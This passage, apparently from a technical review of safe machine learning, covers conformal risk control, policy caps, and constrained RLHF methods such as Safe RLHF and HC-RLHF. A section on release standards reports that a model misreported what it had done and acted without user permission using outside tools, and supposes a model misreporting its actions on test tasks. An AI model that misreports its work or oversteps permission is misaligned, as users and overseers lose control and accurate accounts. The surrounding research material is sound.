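The user may then pick the passing setting that performs best, even when comparing settings on the same data. The guarantee, Pr(risk ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ, has the same form as the Seldonian constraint, and each test has the same function as a Seldonian safety test. If no setting passes, the method returns none.

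One option is to divide δ among the settings, as in the insulin experiment. But with 1,000 cut-offs and δ = 0.1, each p-value would have to be below 0.0001. Fixed-sequence testing is usually much less demanding. The user orders the settings before looking at the data, typically from cautious to bold, and tests each at the full δ until one fails. δ doesn't have to be divided because an unsafe setting can pass only if the first unsafe one in the order passes, and the probability of that is at most δ.

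Suppose the hospital again counts wrong answers among all 99 scans and chooses δ = 0.1. By an exact calculation, a cut-off passes if it gives at most five wrong answers. The cut-offs 0.9 and 0.8 pass and 0.7 fails, so the hospital uses 0.8. The model then answers 60 scans instead of 80, and the radiologists have to read 20 more.

If the hospital limits the share of answers that are wrong, 99 scans are too few. The first test, at 0.9, fails with three errors in 20 answers. Starting at 0.8 would not help, because a model with a true error rate of 10% would make five or fewer errors in 60 answers about 44% of the time. Angelopoulos and colleagues used 5,000 calibration cases to limit this kind of error to 15% for a model that labels photographs, and they excluded cut-offs at which the model answered fewer than 25 cases.

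Learn then Test can also handle several limits at once. In another experiment, a model first decided whether an image was of a kind it knew, and if so, listed the labels that might apply. It was allowed to reject at most 5% of familiar images and to omit the right label from its list at most 1% of the time. With 8,000 calibration images and δ = 0.1, one version of the method broke these limits in 10% of trials, the maximum rate permitted. It also rejected more than 99% of unfamiliar images.

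### An average guarantee or a high-probability one

Conformal risk control limits an average over both the calibration data and the new case, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out. It does not guarantee that any particular hospital's cut-off has a risk of at most 10%. If 1,000 hospitals each calibrated the same model on 99 of their own scans, and could set the cut-off to any value, about 460 would have a true risk above 10%, and about 100 would have a true risk above 14%. The guarantee still holds because the other hospitals' risks are low enough to keep the average at or below 10%.

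The loss in the polyp experiment also varied across the random divisions, with a standard deviation of 0.0114. If the losses were roughly normally distributed, about 45% were above the limit of 0.1. Some of that variation comes from the test images. In a similar experiment with 4,000 calibration images, the standard deviation was 0.0052, but the mean was 0.0996, so the share above the limit was probably about the same. More calibration data makes the excess smaller but not less frequent.

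A high-probability guarantee protects the individual hospital, but it allows fewer errors in the calibration data. For a limit of 10%, the largest permitted numbers are:

| Calibration cases | Average guarantee | 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 9 | 5 |
| 999 | 99 | 87 |
| 9,999 | 999 | about 960 |

The extra confidence nearly halves the number of errors allowed with 99 cases but makes little difference with 9,999. For rare harms, it still requires many more cases. The warehouse manager's limit of one collision per 1,000 trips requires about 3,000 collision-free trips for 95% confidence, but only 999 for an average guarantee.

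Neither guarantee implies the other at the same risk level. With δ = 0.1, a method can satisfy the high-probability guarantee with a risk of exactly 10% in nine calibrations out of ten and a model that is always wrong in the tenth, which gives an average risk of 19%. An average risk of at most 1% implies that the risk exceeds 10% in at most one calibration in ten. But with 99 calibration cases, an average guarantee of 1% allows no errors, whereas testing the high-probability guarantee directly allows five.

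An average guarantee makes sense for a company that recalibrates its model every week at hundreds of sites, because high and low risks will roughly cancel out. A hospital that calibrates once and then uses the same cut-off for years has more reason to accept the trade-offs of a high-probability guarantee. Both guarantees also average over patients, so a model could meet the 10% limit while being wrong for 55% of a group that makes up a tenth of patients and 5% of the rest.

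Both also require calibration data that played no part in training. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *A Domain-Agnostic Scalable AI Safety Ensuring Framework*, try to relax this requirement. After the model, their system adds an optimisation step that picks the best action whose estimated probability of breaking each of the user's constraints is below a chosen threshold. The system estimates this probability with a safety classifier and uses labelled test data to measure how often the classifier is wrong. Because the same data also guide the classifier's training, it will look more reliable on those data than it is. To compensate, the system assumes the least favourable output within a distance ξ of the classifier's actual output.

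Kim and colleagues prove that this gives valid bounds on the classifier's error rates if ξ is "sufficiently large". How large it must be depends on how well the test data represent real inputs and on how sharply the classifier's output can change, both of which are hard to measure for a neural network. Kim and colleagues set ξ to 0.005 in one experiment and to 100,000 divided by the number of test cases in another. The user must also specify in advance how common unsafe cases are. If the user specifies 1% and the true rate is 10%, the estimated probability that an apparently safe action is unsafe will be about ten times too low. The paper reports outcomes up to 140 times safer than those of earlier methods at similar performance, but a user who cannot check both ξ and the assumed rate of unsafe cases does not have the guarantee.

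### Capping how far a new policy may depart from a safe one

The hospital could make its model safer by raising a cut-off, but a robot's policy usually has no such setting. In *Conformal Policy Control*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, Drew Prinster and colleagues create one. They start with a safe policy π₀, whose risk is at most α, and a new policy π_new that somebody has trained, by any method, to earn more reward. They combine the two as

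π_β(a | x) ∝ min( π_new(a | x), β·π₀(a | x) ),

where x is the situation, a is the action, and ∝ means that the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. Before rescaling, no action can be more than β times as likely as under the safe policy.

Suppose the warehouse robot has three routes and has to brake hard for somebody on 1% of trips along route A, 3% along B and 20% along C. The safe policy mostly takes A, and the new one mostly takes C, which is faster.

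| β | Route A | Route B | Route C | Trips with a hard stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (same as safe policy) | 70% | 28% | 2% | 1.9% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 56% | 4% | 2.9% |
| 2 | 23% | 68% | 9% | 4.1% |
| 10 | 17% | 50% | 33% | 8.3% |
| 30 (same as new policy) | 10% | 30% | 60% | 13.0% |

If the manager accepts hard stops on 5% of trips, 2 is the highest of these values that complies. The engineers don't know the true rates, however. They can estimate the risk for each β from the safe policy's records by importance sampling, but choosing the boldest policy that looks safe would favour those whose risk they had underestimated. Conformal policy control therefore adds an imaginary case with the worst possible loss, as conformal risk control does, and gives it the largest weight that any action could have:

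Σ wᵢ × lossᵢ + w_max × B ≤ α,

where all the weights, including w_max, add up to 1. It starts with the smallest β and stops at the last value before this condition first fails. The direction matters because risk does not always rise with β. If B were the dangerous route, the risk would rise until β = 2 and then fall. The method would stop before the dangerous range, as SafeOpt does, even if the new policy beyond it were safe.

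The imaginary case adds more to the estimate when a policy departs further from the safe one. At β = 2, the robot takes route C about 4.5 times as often as in the records, so the imaginary case counts about 4.5 times as much as an average record. With 99 records, this adds 4.4 percentage points to the estimate. β = 2 then fails even if the records match the true rates exactly, while β = 0.5 passes with an estimate of 4.8%. With 999 records, the imaginary case adds less than half a point at β = 2, which then passes.

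To act, the robot can use rejection sampling. It draws an action from the new policy and accepts it with probability

min( 1, β·π₀(a | x) / π_new(a | x) ),

drawing again if it rejects the action. At β = 2 it always accepts A and B but accepts C only one time in 15, so it needs an average of 2.3 draws per decision. If β is small, drawing from the safe policy and adjusting the acceptance rule is more efficient. The user can change α later without retraining either policy, at the price of more computation when the robot acts. The method does need to know how likely each policy is to choose a given action. Language models can provide this because they generate text one piece at a time with known probabilities.

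The guarantee is slightly weaker than α. Prinster and colleagues prove that the expected loss is at most

α + max(α, B − α) × ε,

where ε measures how much β changes, in relative terms, when one record is replaced. If α = 0.05, B = 1 and replacing a record changes β by 2% on average, the bound is 0.069. The exact weights are also too expensive to compute when the records come from several past policies. In practice the researchers treat those policies as a single mixture and estimate the largest weight from samples, which the proof does not cover. They also assume that the first policy really is safe. If nobody has measured its risk, the user has to set α loosely enough to be confident that it is.

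### A limit on performance as a method of exploration

To repeat the process, the robot gathers new records under the capped policy, somebody trains a better policy on them, and the method chooses a new cap. Every policy the robot runs along the way is subject to the limit α, which is what Xu and colleagues mean by safe exploration, though here the limit applies only on average. Prinster and colleagues describe their method as one for safe exploration. It applies a user's limit and a statistical guarantee, both familiar from work on finished models, to an agent that is still learning, so it does not fit a history in which researchers moved on from safe learning to limits on finished models.

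Unlike SafeOpt, conformal policy control needs no assumption about how smoothly the unknown environment behaves. It only requires the agent's own policy to change smoothly with β, which follows from the formula. The user chooses the acceptable risk, and the data determine how far the new policy may move from the old one, whereas in CPO someone has to choose that distance by hand.

The first of three main experiments tested a related method instead of the cap on policies. This method chooses a cut-off when more caution can increase the loss. GPT-3.5-Turbo had answered several thousand medical questions, and another model had split each answer into separate claims. The method removed claims below a confidence cut-off to limit the loss, which was the share of the remaining claims that were false. Removing more claims can increase this share. If an answer has ten claims, two of them false, removing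 four true claims raises the share from 20% to 33%.

The researchers tried 20 limits between 0.5% and 10%, each on 25 random divisions of the data. The method kept the average share of false claims within every limit. It also retained at least as many true claims as Learn then Test or conformal risk control with the adjusted loss, and often many more. Learn then Test was at a disadvantage because it guarantees the limit with high probability, while the others guarantee it only on average. GPT-3.5-Turbo also judged which claims were false by comparing them with reference answers, so the limit applies to that model's judgements and not directly to medical accuracy.

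In the second experiment, an algorithm chose which records to learn from next, looking for those it was most uncertain about. These tended to be unusual records, which the researchers had made more likely to count as infeasible. The data covered robot arms, aircraft wing noise and medical spending. The algorithm started with 48 records, only about ten of them for calibration, and then chose ten more, one at a time. With the cap, the rate of infeasible choices stayed within the 20% limit while prediction error fell. In some cases the error ended up lower than without the cap, which may be partly because infeasible records also had noisier labels.

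The third experiment imitated the design of biological molecules. A small language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences of 32 symbols, and a synthetic function scored them by how well they matched four hidden patterns. Sequences containing forbidden pairs of neighbouring symbols were infeasible, like a protein that a laboratory cannot produce, and scored nothing. The model learned from the scores of its earlier proposals. Without a cap, more than 80% of its proposals were soon infeasible. The cap controlled this rate, and with α above 0.6 the model's results were slightly better than without a cap, probably because it wasted fewer attempts on infeasible sequences.

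This is an exception to the usual trade-off between reward and safety, but a limit above 60% is very loose. Such a limit makes sense when a violation only wastes an attempt, but it would be unacceptable if a violation meant a robot hitting someone. The experiment does not show that a strict limit would also improve performance.

A supplementary experiment compared the cap with adjusting an optimiser by hand. The task was to find the highest point of a two-dimensional function with unknown infeasible regions, while keeping infeasible attempts to at most 40%. A standard optimiser exceeded this limit at all three levels of randomness tested. With the cap, the same optimiser stayed below 40% each time and found solutions that were about as good or slightly better. Without the cap, a user would have had to keep trying other settings, making more infeasible attempts each time, and might not have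 found one that met the limit.

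## Safety constraints in language model training

A language model is also a policy. The situation is a prompt, such as a user's question, and the action is the model's whole response. Multipliers and safety tests therefore work for language models too, but they require a numerical measure of harm. Harmful responses are harder to count than a robot's collisions because no simple formula identifies them. People also can't read every response that a model generates during training, so developers train a second model to predict how people would judge the responses.

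### From human preferences to rewards

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It starts with a language model that has already learned to follow instructions from examples. The model generates several responses to each prompt, and people compare them in pairs and pick the better one. From these choices, a reward model learns to give each response y to a prompt x a score r(x, y), such that

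Pr(people prefer y₁ to y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁))).

The formula predicts that people will prefer y₁ to y₂ 73% of the time if y₁ scores one point higher, and 88% of the time if it scores two points higher. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher. Responses tend to get worse when training maximises the score alone, so developers add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

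The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding ten points to every score would not change any prediction. This is fine for a reward, which only has to rank responses, but a safety limit needs a fixed zero point that separates safe responses from unsafe ones.

A single score also has to combine helpfulness and harm, so each annotator must decide how to weigh them. If someone asks how to get into a neighbour's flat, for example, the most helpful response may also be the most harmful.

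### A separate model for harm

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked annotators to judge helpfulness and harm separately. Annotators first labelled each response as safe or unsafe, and it counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. They then ranked pairs of responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Separating the judgments raised agreement between annotators somewhat, to 69% on helpfulness and 67% on safety, from 62% when they gave one overall preference.

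The helpfulness rankings train a reward model. The harmlessness rankings train a cost model, which gives more harmful responses a higher cost C(x, y). To fix the zero, Dai and colleagues also used the safety labels. They treated each label as a comparison with an imaginary response exactly on the border between safe and unsafe, so unsafe responses should cost more than 0 and safe ones less. The language model then has to

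maximise E[r(x, y)] subject to E[C(x, y)] ≤ 0,

and a Lagrange multiplier adjusts the penalty on cost during training. Dai and colleagues would have preferred to require C ≤ 0 for every response. They considered this too hard to achieve with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average and let the user make that limit stricter.

A limit on the average cost lets very harmless responses offset harmful ones. If 90% of responses have a cost of −2 and 10% have a cost of 15, the average is −0.3, and the model meets the limit although one response in ten is harmful. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) mentions a newer method, RAD, that constrains the distribution of costs instead of only the average.

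Dai and colleagues ran three rounds of Safe RLHF on Alpaca-7B, a small language model. From the second round on, researchers also attacked the model to find prompts that still led to harmful responses, and added these to the training data. On the evaluation prompts, annotators judged 53.08% of the original model's responses harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. Human judges and OpenAI's GPT-4 also rated the final model more helpful. As with the simulated ant, fixed penalties did worse than an adjustable multiplier. Dai and colleagues tried seven penalty weights between 0.01 and 100. The extreme weights sacrificed either helpfulness or harmlessness, and even the best ones, 1 and 2, did worse than the multiplier.

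The gain in helpfulness is less certain than the drop in harm. Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, point out that the Safe RLHF study used the same provocative prompts to judge both helpfulness and harm. In their own early experiments, this made safe models look more helpful than people judged them to be, so they measured helpfulness on ordinary prompts.

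Alpaca-7B also had a lot of room for improvement. In *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) applied Safe RLHF to Llama3-8B-Instruct, which started out much safer, and it became less safe on all seven benchmarks. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 1.4% to 14.4% on one set and from 7.5% to 41.3% on another. Niu and colleagues were promoting a rival method and may not have tuned Safe RLHF as well as its inventors would. But the constraint itself could explain this result. If a model starts well below its limit, the multiplier falls to zero, and training then rewards only helpfulness until the average cost reaches the limit. Because a safe model can become less safe without exceeding the limit, a user might also want to compare the trained model with the original.

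### A pessimistic constraint and a safety test

Safe RLHF always returns a model, and gives no stated confidence that its average cost will be within the limit on new prompts. In 2025 Chittepu and colleagues added a Seldonian safety test. Their algorithm is called HC-RLHF, where HC stands for "high-confidence". It tests its candidate on prompts set aside for that purpose, and returns it only if an upper confidence bound on the average cost, from Student's t distribution, is at most the limit d. During training, the candidate has to meet a deliberately pessimistic version of the constraint,

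(average cost) + K × s ≤ d,

where s is the standard deviation of the cost. A Lagrange multiplier enforces this, as in Safe RLHF. The pessimism comes from the factor

K = 4t/√B + 2t/√m,

where B is the number of responses in a training batch, m is the number of test prompts, and t is about 1.3 for δ = 0.1. The second term is twice the margin of the coming test, as in the *Science* algorithm. The first is there because training sees only a small batch at a time.

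Suppose the costs have a standard deviation of 5, each batch has 100 responses, and the test uses 4,000 prompts. K is then about 0.56, so the training target is an average cost 2.8 points below the limit. The test requires a margin of only 0.1. Almost all of the pessimism comes from the first term, and this pessimism makes the candidate considerably safer than it needs to be to pass.

Because the constraint includes s, a model can lower its bound by making its costs less varied as well as by lowering them. The penalty formula implies that, in this example, a response more than 1.8 standard deviations below the average cost would receive a smaller penalty if it were slightly more harmful. This side effect probably does little damage because such responses are rare and very safe, but a larger K would affect more responses.

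The guarantee has the same proof and assumptions as the guarantees of other Seldonian algorithms that use the t-test. One of these assumptions is that users' prompts will resemble the test prompts.

### What the experiments show

Chittepu and colleagues first measured how often HC-RLHF fails. They ran it 30 times on Qwen2-1.5B, with d = 0, δ = 0.1 and 1,000 training examples per run. Every candidate passed its safety test, and none exceeded the limit on a large separate dataset.

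An algorithm with a failure rate of 9.5% would complete 30 independent runs without a failure 5% of the time. The result therefore supports a failure rate below about 10% with 95% confidence, which is only just enough for δ = 0.1. The runs were also not fully independent, because they all drew examples from the same pool. Every candidate passed the safety test, so the outcome would have been the same without it. The runs are evidence that the pessimistic constraint works, but they provide little evidence about the test.

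The second experiment compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF under stricter limits. It used Llama3.2-3B, 72,000 examples and a safety test on 4,000 more, with a single run at each limit:

| Limit on average cost | 0 | −4 | −7 | −9 | −12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | met | met | met | broken | broken |
| HC-RLHF | met | met | met | met | met |

Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that one run is too few to estimate a failure rate. The pattern would also be expected from the pessimistic constraint alone, because Safe RLHF targets the limit and can easily end up slightly above it, while HC-RLHF targets a point below it. Safe RLHF might have done just as well with a limit a few points lower, but users would still have no way to check whether the model met the limit before using it.

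Chittepu and colleagues also had GPT-4 compare responses from the two Llama3.2-3B models:

| Prompts and criterion | HC-RLHF better | Tie | Safe RLHF better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 83 prompts on harmful topics, overall | 27.7% | 55.4% | 16.9% |
| 100 test prompts, helpfulness | 55% | 15% | 30% |
| 100 test prompts, harmlessness | 46% | 25% | 29% |

Both models beat the one they started from in the same three comparisons. HC-RLHF won 72%, 87% and 85% of the time, and Safe RLHF won 63%, 76% and 77%.

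In the first row of the table, HC-RLHF has 23 wins and 14 losses. If the two models were equally good, it would do at least this well about 9% of the time. Its leads in harmlessness and helpfulness are more convincing, since they would occur by chance about 3% and less than 1% of the time, respectively. These results still compare only one trained model of each kind, and another training run might have produced a different winner.

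HC-RLHF was also more helpful than Safe RLHF, which is surprising because its constraint is stricter. When the cost model rated both responses safe, HC-RLHF's had the higher learned reward 70% of the time with Llama3.2-3B and 92% with Qwen2.5-3B. Every policy that satisfies HC-RLHF's constraint also satisfies Safe RLHF's, so the highest reward available to Safe RLHF is at least as high. Safe RLHF must therefore have fallen short of what its own constraint allowed, perhaps because its training was less stable. Better optimisation, rather than the confidence bound, could account for part of the difference.

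### A guarantee about a score

HC-RLHF's guarantee applies to the average output of the cost model, not directly to harm. If the cost model rates a dangerous response as harmless, the safety test will also treat it as harmless, and more test prompts will not correct the error.

Such errors are common. In the second and third rounds of Safe RLHF, the cost model matched annotators' safety labels on about 85% of test responses and ranked about three-quarters of response pairs correctly. Training may make the problem worse because it favours responses with a high reward and a low *predicted* cost, which can include harmful responses that the cost model misses. The Road Runner agent similarly found a gap in its Blocker.

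A cost limit in HC-RLHF, whether 0 or −9, is also hard to interpret. Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model only on rankings. They left out the safety labels that Dai and colleagues had used, which they describe as artificially inflating the costs of harmful responses and deflating those of harmless ones. Without the labels, training depends only on differences between costs, so it doesn't determine which cost separates safe responses from unsafe ones. The model might give a harmless joke a cost of −3 or 3, as long as worse responses to the same prompt get higher costs. A hospital can discuss whether a 2% rate of harmful responses is too high, but it can't tell whether it should want an average cost of −4 or −7.

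Human judgements could solve both problems in the safety test, even if training still relies on a cost model. Training needs scores for an enormous number of responses, but the test takes place only once. Suppose people labelled responses to 2,000 test prompts and found 49 of them harmful, the 2.45% rate that Safe RLHF achieved. An exact calculation would then put the true rate below 3.1% with 95% confidence. This would guarantee a limit on harm as annotators see it, in units that the user understands. Human labelling would cost more than running a cost model, and annotators disagree and make mistakes. But training could not exploit their mistakes so easily, because the language model would never have trained against their judgements of the test responses.

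### Training without a multiplier

Adjusting a multiplier during training takes a lot of compute and is often unstable, because the algorithm must repeatedly use noisy samples to estimate how unsafe a language model's outputs are as the model changes. Wachi and colleagues' SACPO algorithm avoids this by training a model first for helpfulness and then for safety.

It relies on a formula for the best policy when training includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model π_ref. If β is the weight of that penalty and g measures safety, with higher values for safer responses, the best policy for a given λ is

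π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · e^((r + λg)/β) = [π_ref(y | x) · e^(r/β)] · e^(λg/β).

The part in square brackets is the best policy for helpfulness alone. Starting from that policy and training it for safety therefore leads to the same result as training for both at once. Suppose β and λ are both 1, and a model has three possible responses to a risky request:

| Response | r | g | Starting model | After helpfulness training | After safety training |
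|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed instructions | 2 | −3 | 40% | 70% | 4% |
| General information | 1 | 1 | 40% | 26% | 81% |
| Refusal | 0 | 1 | 20% | 5% | 15% |

Helpfulness training first makes the dangerous response more likely, and safety training then reduces its probability to almost zero. The response that gives general information ends up much more likely than the refusal because the effect of helpfulness training persists through safety training.

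Each step can use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on pairs of responses without a separate reward or cost model. DPO raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one, using the starting model as the baseline. The two steps can use different data, and developers can apply the second to a model that someone else has already trained to be helpful.

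The drawback is that nobody knows the right λ, which in theory is the value at which the policy just meets the limit. In practice, Wachi and colleagues tried a wide range of values and compared the results. They also proposed a variant that needs less computation. It trains one very cautious model with a large λ and then averages its weights with those of the helpful model in different proportions. Both methods produce several models, and the user has to measure which are safe enough. If the user tests them all on the same data, the test needs a correction like the ones in Learn then Test.

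Wachi and colleagues prove a bound on how far the model can exceed its limit, but it assumes that the true reward and safety scores are linear functions of known features. The bound also contains the factor e^(2Γ/β), where Γ reflects the uncertainty in both scores and in λ. With β = 0.1, as in most of their experiments, even Γ = 0.5 makes this factor about 22,000. The useful evidence comes from the experiment on Alpaca-7B, where several versions of SACPO beat Safe RLHF in both helpfulness and harmlessness, according to GPT-4. The order of the two steps usually made little difference, as the formula predicts, but Wachi and colleagues could not fully explain the cases where it did.

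Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BSO*, reduce training to a single step. Their method requires only knowing which of two responses is more helpful and whether each is safe. An unsafe response incurs a fixed penalty, P. As P grows without limit, the best policy never gives an unsafe response. Dai and colleagues had replaced this strict requirement with an average.

A very large P makes training unstable, so BSO gets much of its effect by editing the data. If the more helpful response is unsafe and the other is safe, BSO relabels the safe one as preferred. If both are unsafe, it drops the pair. It then trains on the remaining data with a moderate P. An earlier method, SafeDPO, is a special case of BSO. In tests on models with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters, BSO did better than Safe RLHF, SACPO and SafeDPO on both helpfulness and the share of harmless responses.

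BSO drops the limit, so the user again has to choose a penalty, which is difficult. Nguyen and colleagues tried values from 5 to 50 on the smaller model and found that 30 worked best. Lower values left too many harmful responses, but values of 40 or more also reduced the share of harmless responses. A second setting, which controls how strongly training emphasises pairs with one safe and one unsafe response, worked best at 0.2 and ruined both measures at 1.0. Because responses are labelled only as safe or unsafe, an insult counts as just as bad as instructions for a weapon. The main evaluation relied on a cost model from the Safe RLHF project, which matched people's safety labels 86% of the time.

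Neither method includes a safety test, but either could produce a candidate model for one. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* leaves the model's weights unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost as the model generates text. A user could test that system in the same way.

### Release standards at OpenAI

Companies that develop the largest models also weigh helpfulness against harm, though not necessarily with an explicit limit. In 2025 OpenAI introduced "safe-completion" training with GPT-5. Earlier safety training had taught models either to comply with a request or to refuse it. Safe-completion training instead scores the response itself, so a model can answer part of a risky question in general terms. The reward is a helpfulness score multiplied by a safety score, both between 0 and 1. A completely unsafe response gets a reward of 0, but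 a response that scores 1 for helpfulness and 0.6 for safety gets a higher reward (0.6) than one that scores 0.5 for helpfulness and 1 for safety (0.5). The reward therefore allows some safety to be traded for helpfulness and sets no limit on average harm.

OpenAI applies something closer to a limit when it decides whether to release a finished model. In September 2026 it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. The model was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks without help. But *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had become worse in two areas. It was not always honest about what it had done, and it sometimes went ahead without the user's permission, even using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Jain said the model fell short of the company's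 standards, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026).

This decision resembles a Seldonian safety test because better performance could not make up for unsafe behaviour, and the outcome was in effect No Solution Found. Jain's comparison with the previous model also resembles the algorithms that require a new policy to be no worse than the old one, except that OpenAI looked at specific kinds of harm.

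OpenAI does not appear to have published an error probability for its release standards. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, instead describes several layers of protection: isolated environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring when staff use a model, and further safeguards after release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published the same day the cancellation became public, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally this would be a safety case, a full argument from evidence about the risks, as used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

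Some thresholds are based on what a model can do rather than the harm it causes. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI announced that a model called Astra had reached the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity because, with the right tools, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. A model that crosses this threshold needs stronger safeguards before release, even if it has not behaved badly.

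An error probability would matter for a decision like the one about GPT-6.1 Astra. Suppose the old model misreports its actions in 20 of 1,000 test tasks and the new one in 30. If the two were equally honest, the new model would do at least this much worse almost one time in ten, so the company might hold back a model that had not become worse. It might also release a model that had become worse, because even if both models misreport 20 times, the new one's true rate could be a percentage point higher (at 95% confidence), an increase of about half. To rule out an increase of more than 0.1 percentage points, the company would have to test each model on roughly 100,000 tasks.

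## Choosing the measure and the limit for an application

Before a company can test whether its model misreports its own work too often, someone has to decide what counts as misreporting and how much is too much. The algorithms in the earlier sections require both choices as inputs, and they can limit only the harm that the chosen measure records.

### From harm to a number

*Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) takes a definition from safety engineering and applies it to learned models. It defines safety as reducing both the risk of harmful events and the uncertainty about them. An unwanted outcome counts as a harm only if its severity exceeds some threshold. For example, a streaming service that picks the wrong video quality has made an error but hasn't endangered anyone. Risk is the expected severity of harm when the probabilities are known. Uncertainty means the probabilities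 are unknown, for example because the data contain no cases of a kind the model will encounter.

Known risks and situations missing from the records need different remedies. If the warehouse robot hits someone on 3 in 1,000 trips through the packing area, driving more slowly may reduce that risk. If no recorded trip includes a forklift blocking the aisle, an expected cost computed from the records doesn't account for that situation. The engineers then need new data, or a rule that keeps the robot away from blocked aisles.

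Ordinary training minimises an average loss, so it deals only with risk. Varshney points out that the usual loss functions also measure the distance between a prediction and the truth rather than harm. Suppose a model predicts a patient's blood sugar before a meal and is wrong by 40 milligrams per decilitre. The squared error is 1,600 in either direction, but a prediction that is too high leads to an overdose of insulin, the more urgent danger. The same error also matters more if the true value is 80 than if it is 250. A measure of harm therefore has to account for the direction of the error and the patient's condition, and a doctor has to supply that knowledge.

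Averages also work better for applications that make many predictions. A news website makes millions, so its good and bad results even out. A clinic that uses a model on only a few patients cannot rely on this, and Varshney argues that it should care more about the largest error than the average one.

### Averages, chances and worst cases

The warehouse manager might compare two policies by the working days staff lose to injuries each month. Under the first, robots often bump into people at low speed, and staff lose no days in half of the months and two days in each of the others. Under the second, robots almost never touch anyone, but in one month out of a hundred a robot crushes somebody's foot, resulting in 100 lost days.

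| Measure | Frequent bumps | Rare disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Average days lost per month | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of losing more than 10 days | 0% | 1% |
| Average over the worst 5% of months | 2 | 20 |
| Worst possible month | 2 | 100 |

A limit on the average, as in the usual CMDP, treats these policies as equally safe. A limit on the chance of exceeding 10 days separates them only if the manager sets the permitted chance below 1%. At 2%, the second policy passes, and it would still pass if the accident cost 1,000 days, because the measure doesn't depend on how far the cost exceeds 10 days. In finance, this kind of limit is called a value-at-risk constraint.

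Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average over a chosen worst share of outcomes, so it does respond to the size of a disaster. Here, 1% of months have 100 lost days and the rest of the worst 5% have none, so the worst 5% average 20 lost days. The share has to be small to distinguish the two policies, though, because the worst half of months averages two lost days under both.

The strictest kind of limit applies to every state or step. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Wachi, Shen and Sui, describes seven common forms of constraint and how one can be used in place of another. For example, the chance that a robot enters a forbidden zone during a trip is at most the expected number of steps it spends there. An algorithm can therefore limit the expected number, which is easier, and this also limits the chance. But it can be needlessly strict. If a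 robot enters the zone on one trip in 1,000 and stays for 20 steps, the chance is 0.001 and the expected number is 0.02. This robot would meet a limit of 0.001 on the chance but fail a limit of 0.001 on the expected number.

The period the limit covers matters too. If a robot has an independent 0.1% chance of an accident at each step, it has a 63% chance of at least one accident in 1,000 steps.

The form of the limit also seems to affect whether an algorithm can guarantee safety while it learns. The survey lists 17 studies of agents that learn by acting under a limit on expected total cost, and reports a safety guarantee during training for only one. It reports such a guarantee for nine of the ten studies with limits that must hold with certainty at every step. One likely reason is that an algorithm with a suitable model can check a single step before the agent takes it, but an average over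 whole trips can only be measured afterwards.

### Enforcing a limit on the chance of exceedance

*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) presents Canary, an algorithm that limits the chance that total cost exceeds a threshold. Counting the training runs that exceed the threshold is the direct way to estimate this chance. But if the permitted chance is 2%, a policy at that limit exceeds the threshold in only about two runs out of 100, and the count doesn't show how close the other runs came.

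Canary instead uses the average cost μ and the standard deviation σ. Cantelli's inequality gives a bound on the chance that the cost C reaches a level ℓ above its average:

Pr(C ≥ ℓ) ≤ σ² / (σ² + (ℓ − μ)²).

To keep this bound at or below a permitted chance ε, the policy has to satisfy

μ + σ√(1/ε − 1) ≤ ℓ.

For ε = 0.02 the square root is exactly 7, so the average must be at least seven standard deviations below the line. About two would be enough if costs followed a normal distribution. Cantelli's inequality gives a larger margin because it holds for every distribution, and no general bound based only on μ and σ can be tighter.

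The policy with frequent bumps has μ = 1 and σ = 1, so μ + 7σ = 8, which is below 10, and it passes. The policy with the rare disaster has the same average but σ ≈ 9.9, which gives about 71. It fails even though its true chance of exceedance, 1%, is within the permitted 2%. A manager might welcome that result, but it depends on knowing the true μ and σ. There is a 37% chance that 100 months of records would contain no accident, in which case both estimates would be zero and the dangerous policy would pass. Tangri and Calliess claim stable estimates only for tasks in which the share of runs with any cost is larger than the permitted chance, and here that share is 1% while the permitted chance is 2%.

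To train a policy this way, Canary splits the square of the total cost into contributions from each step. A step with cost c in a run with cost y so far contributes c² + 2yc. For costs of 1 and then 2, the contributions are 1 and 4 + 4 = 8, which add up to 3² = 9. The same mistake therefore counts for more in a run that has already gone badly, so the policy needs the cost so far as an input. The updates otherwise follow CPO. If no nearby policy would bring the average cost within ℓ, Canary first reduces the average cost. If a nearby policy can meet that limit but not the Cantelli condition, Canary works toward the condition. It tries to increase reward only when it can satisfy both.

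Tangri and Calliess compared Canary with other algorithms on three simulated tasks, with 30 runs each and a permitted chance of 2%. The table gives the average chance of exceedance in the second half of training, followed by the reward:

| Method | Ant with a battery budget | Robot among hazards | Icy lake |
|---|---|---|---|
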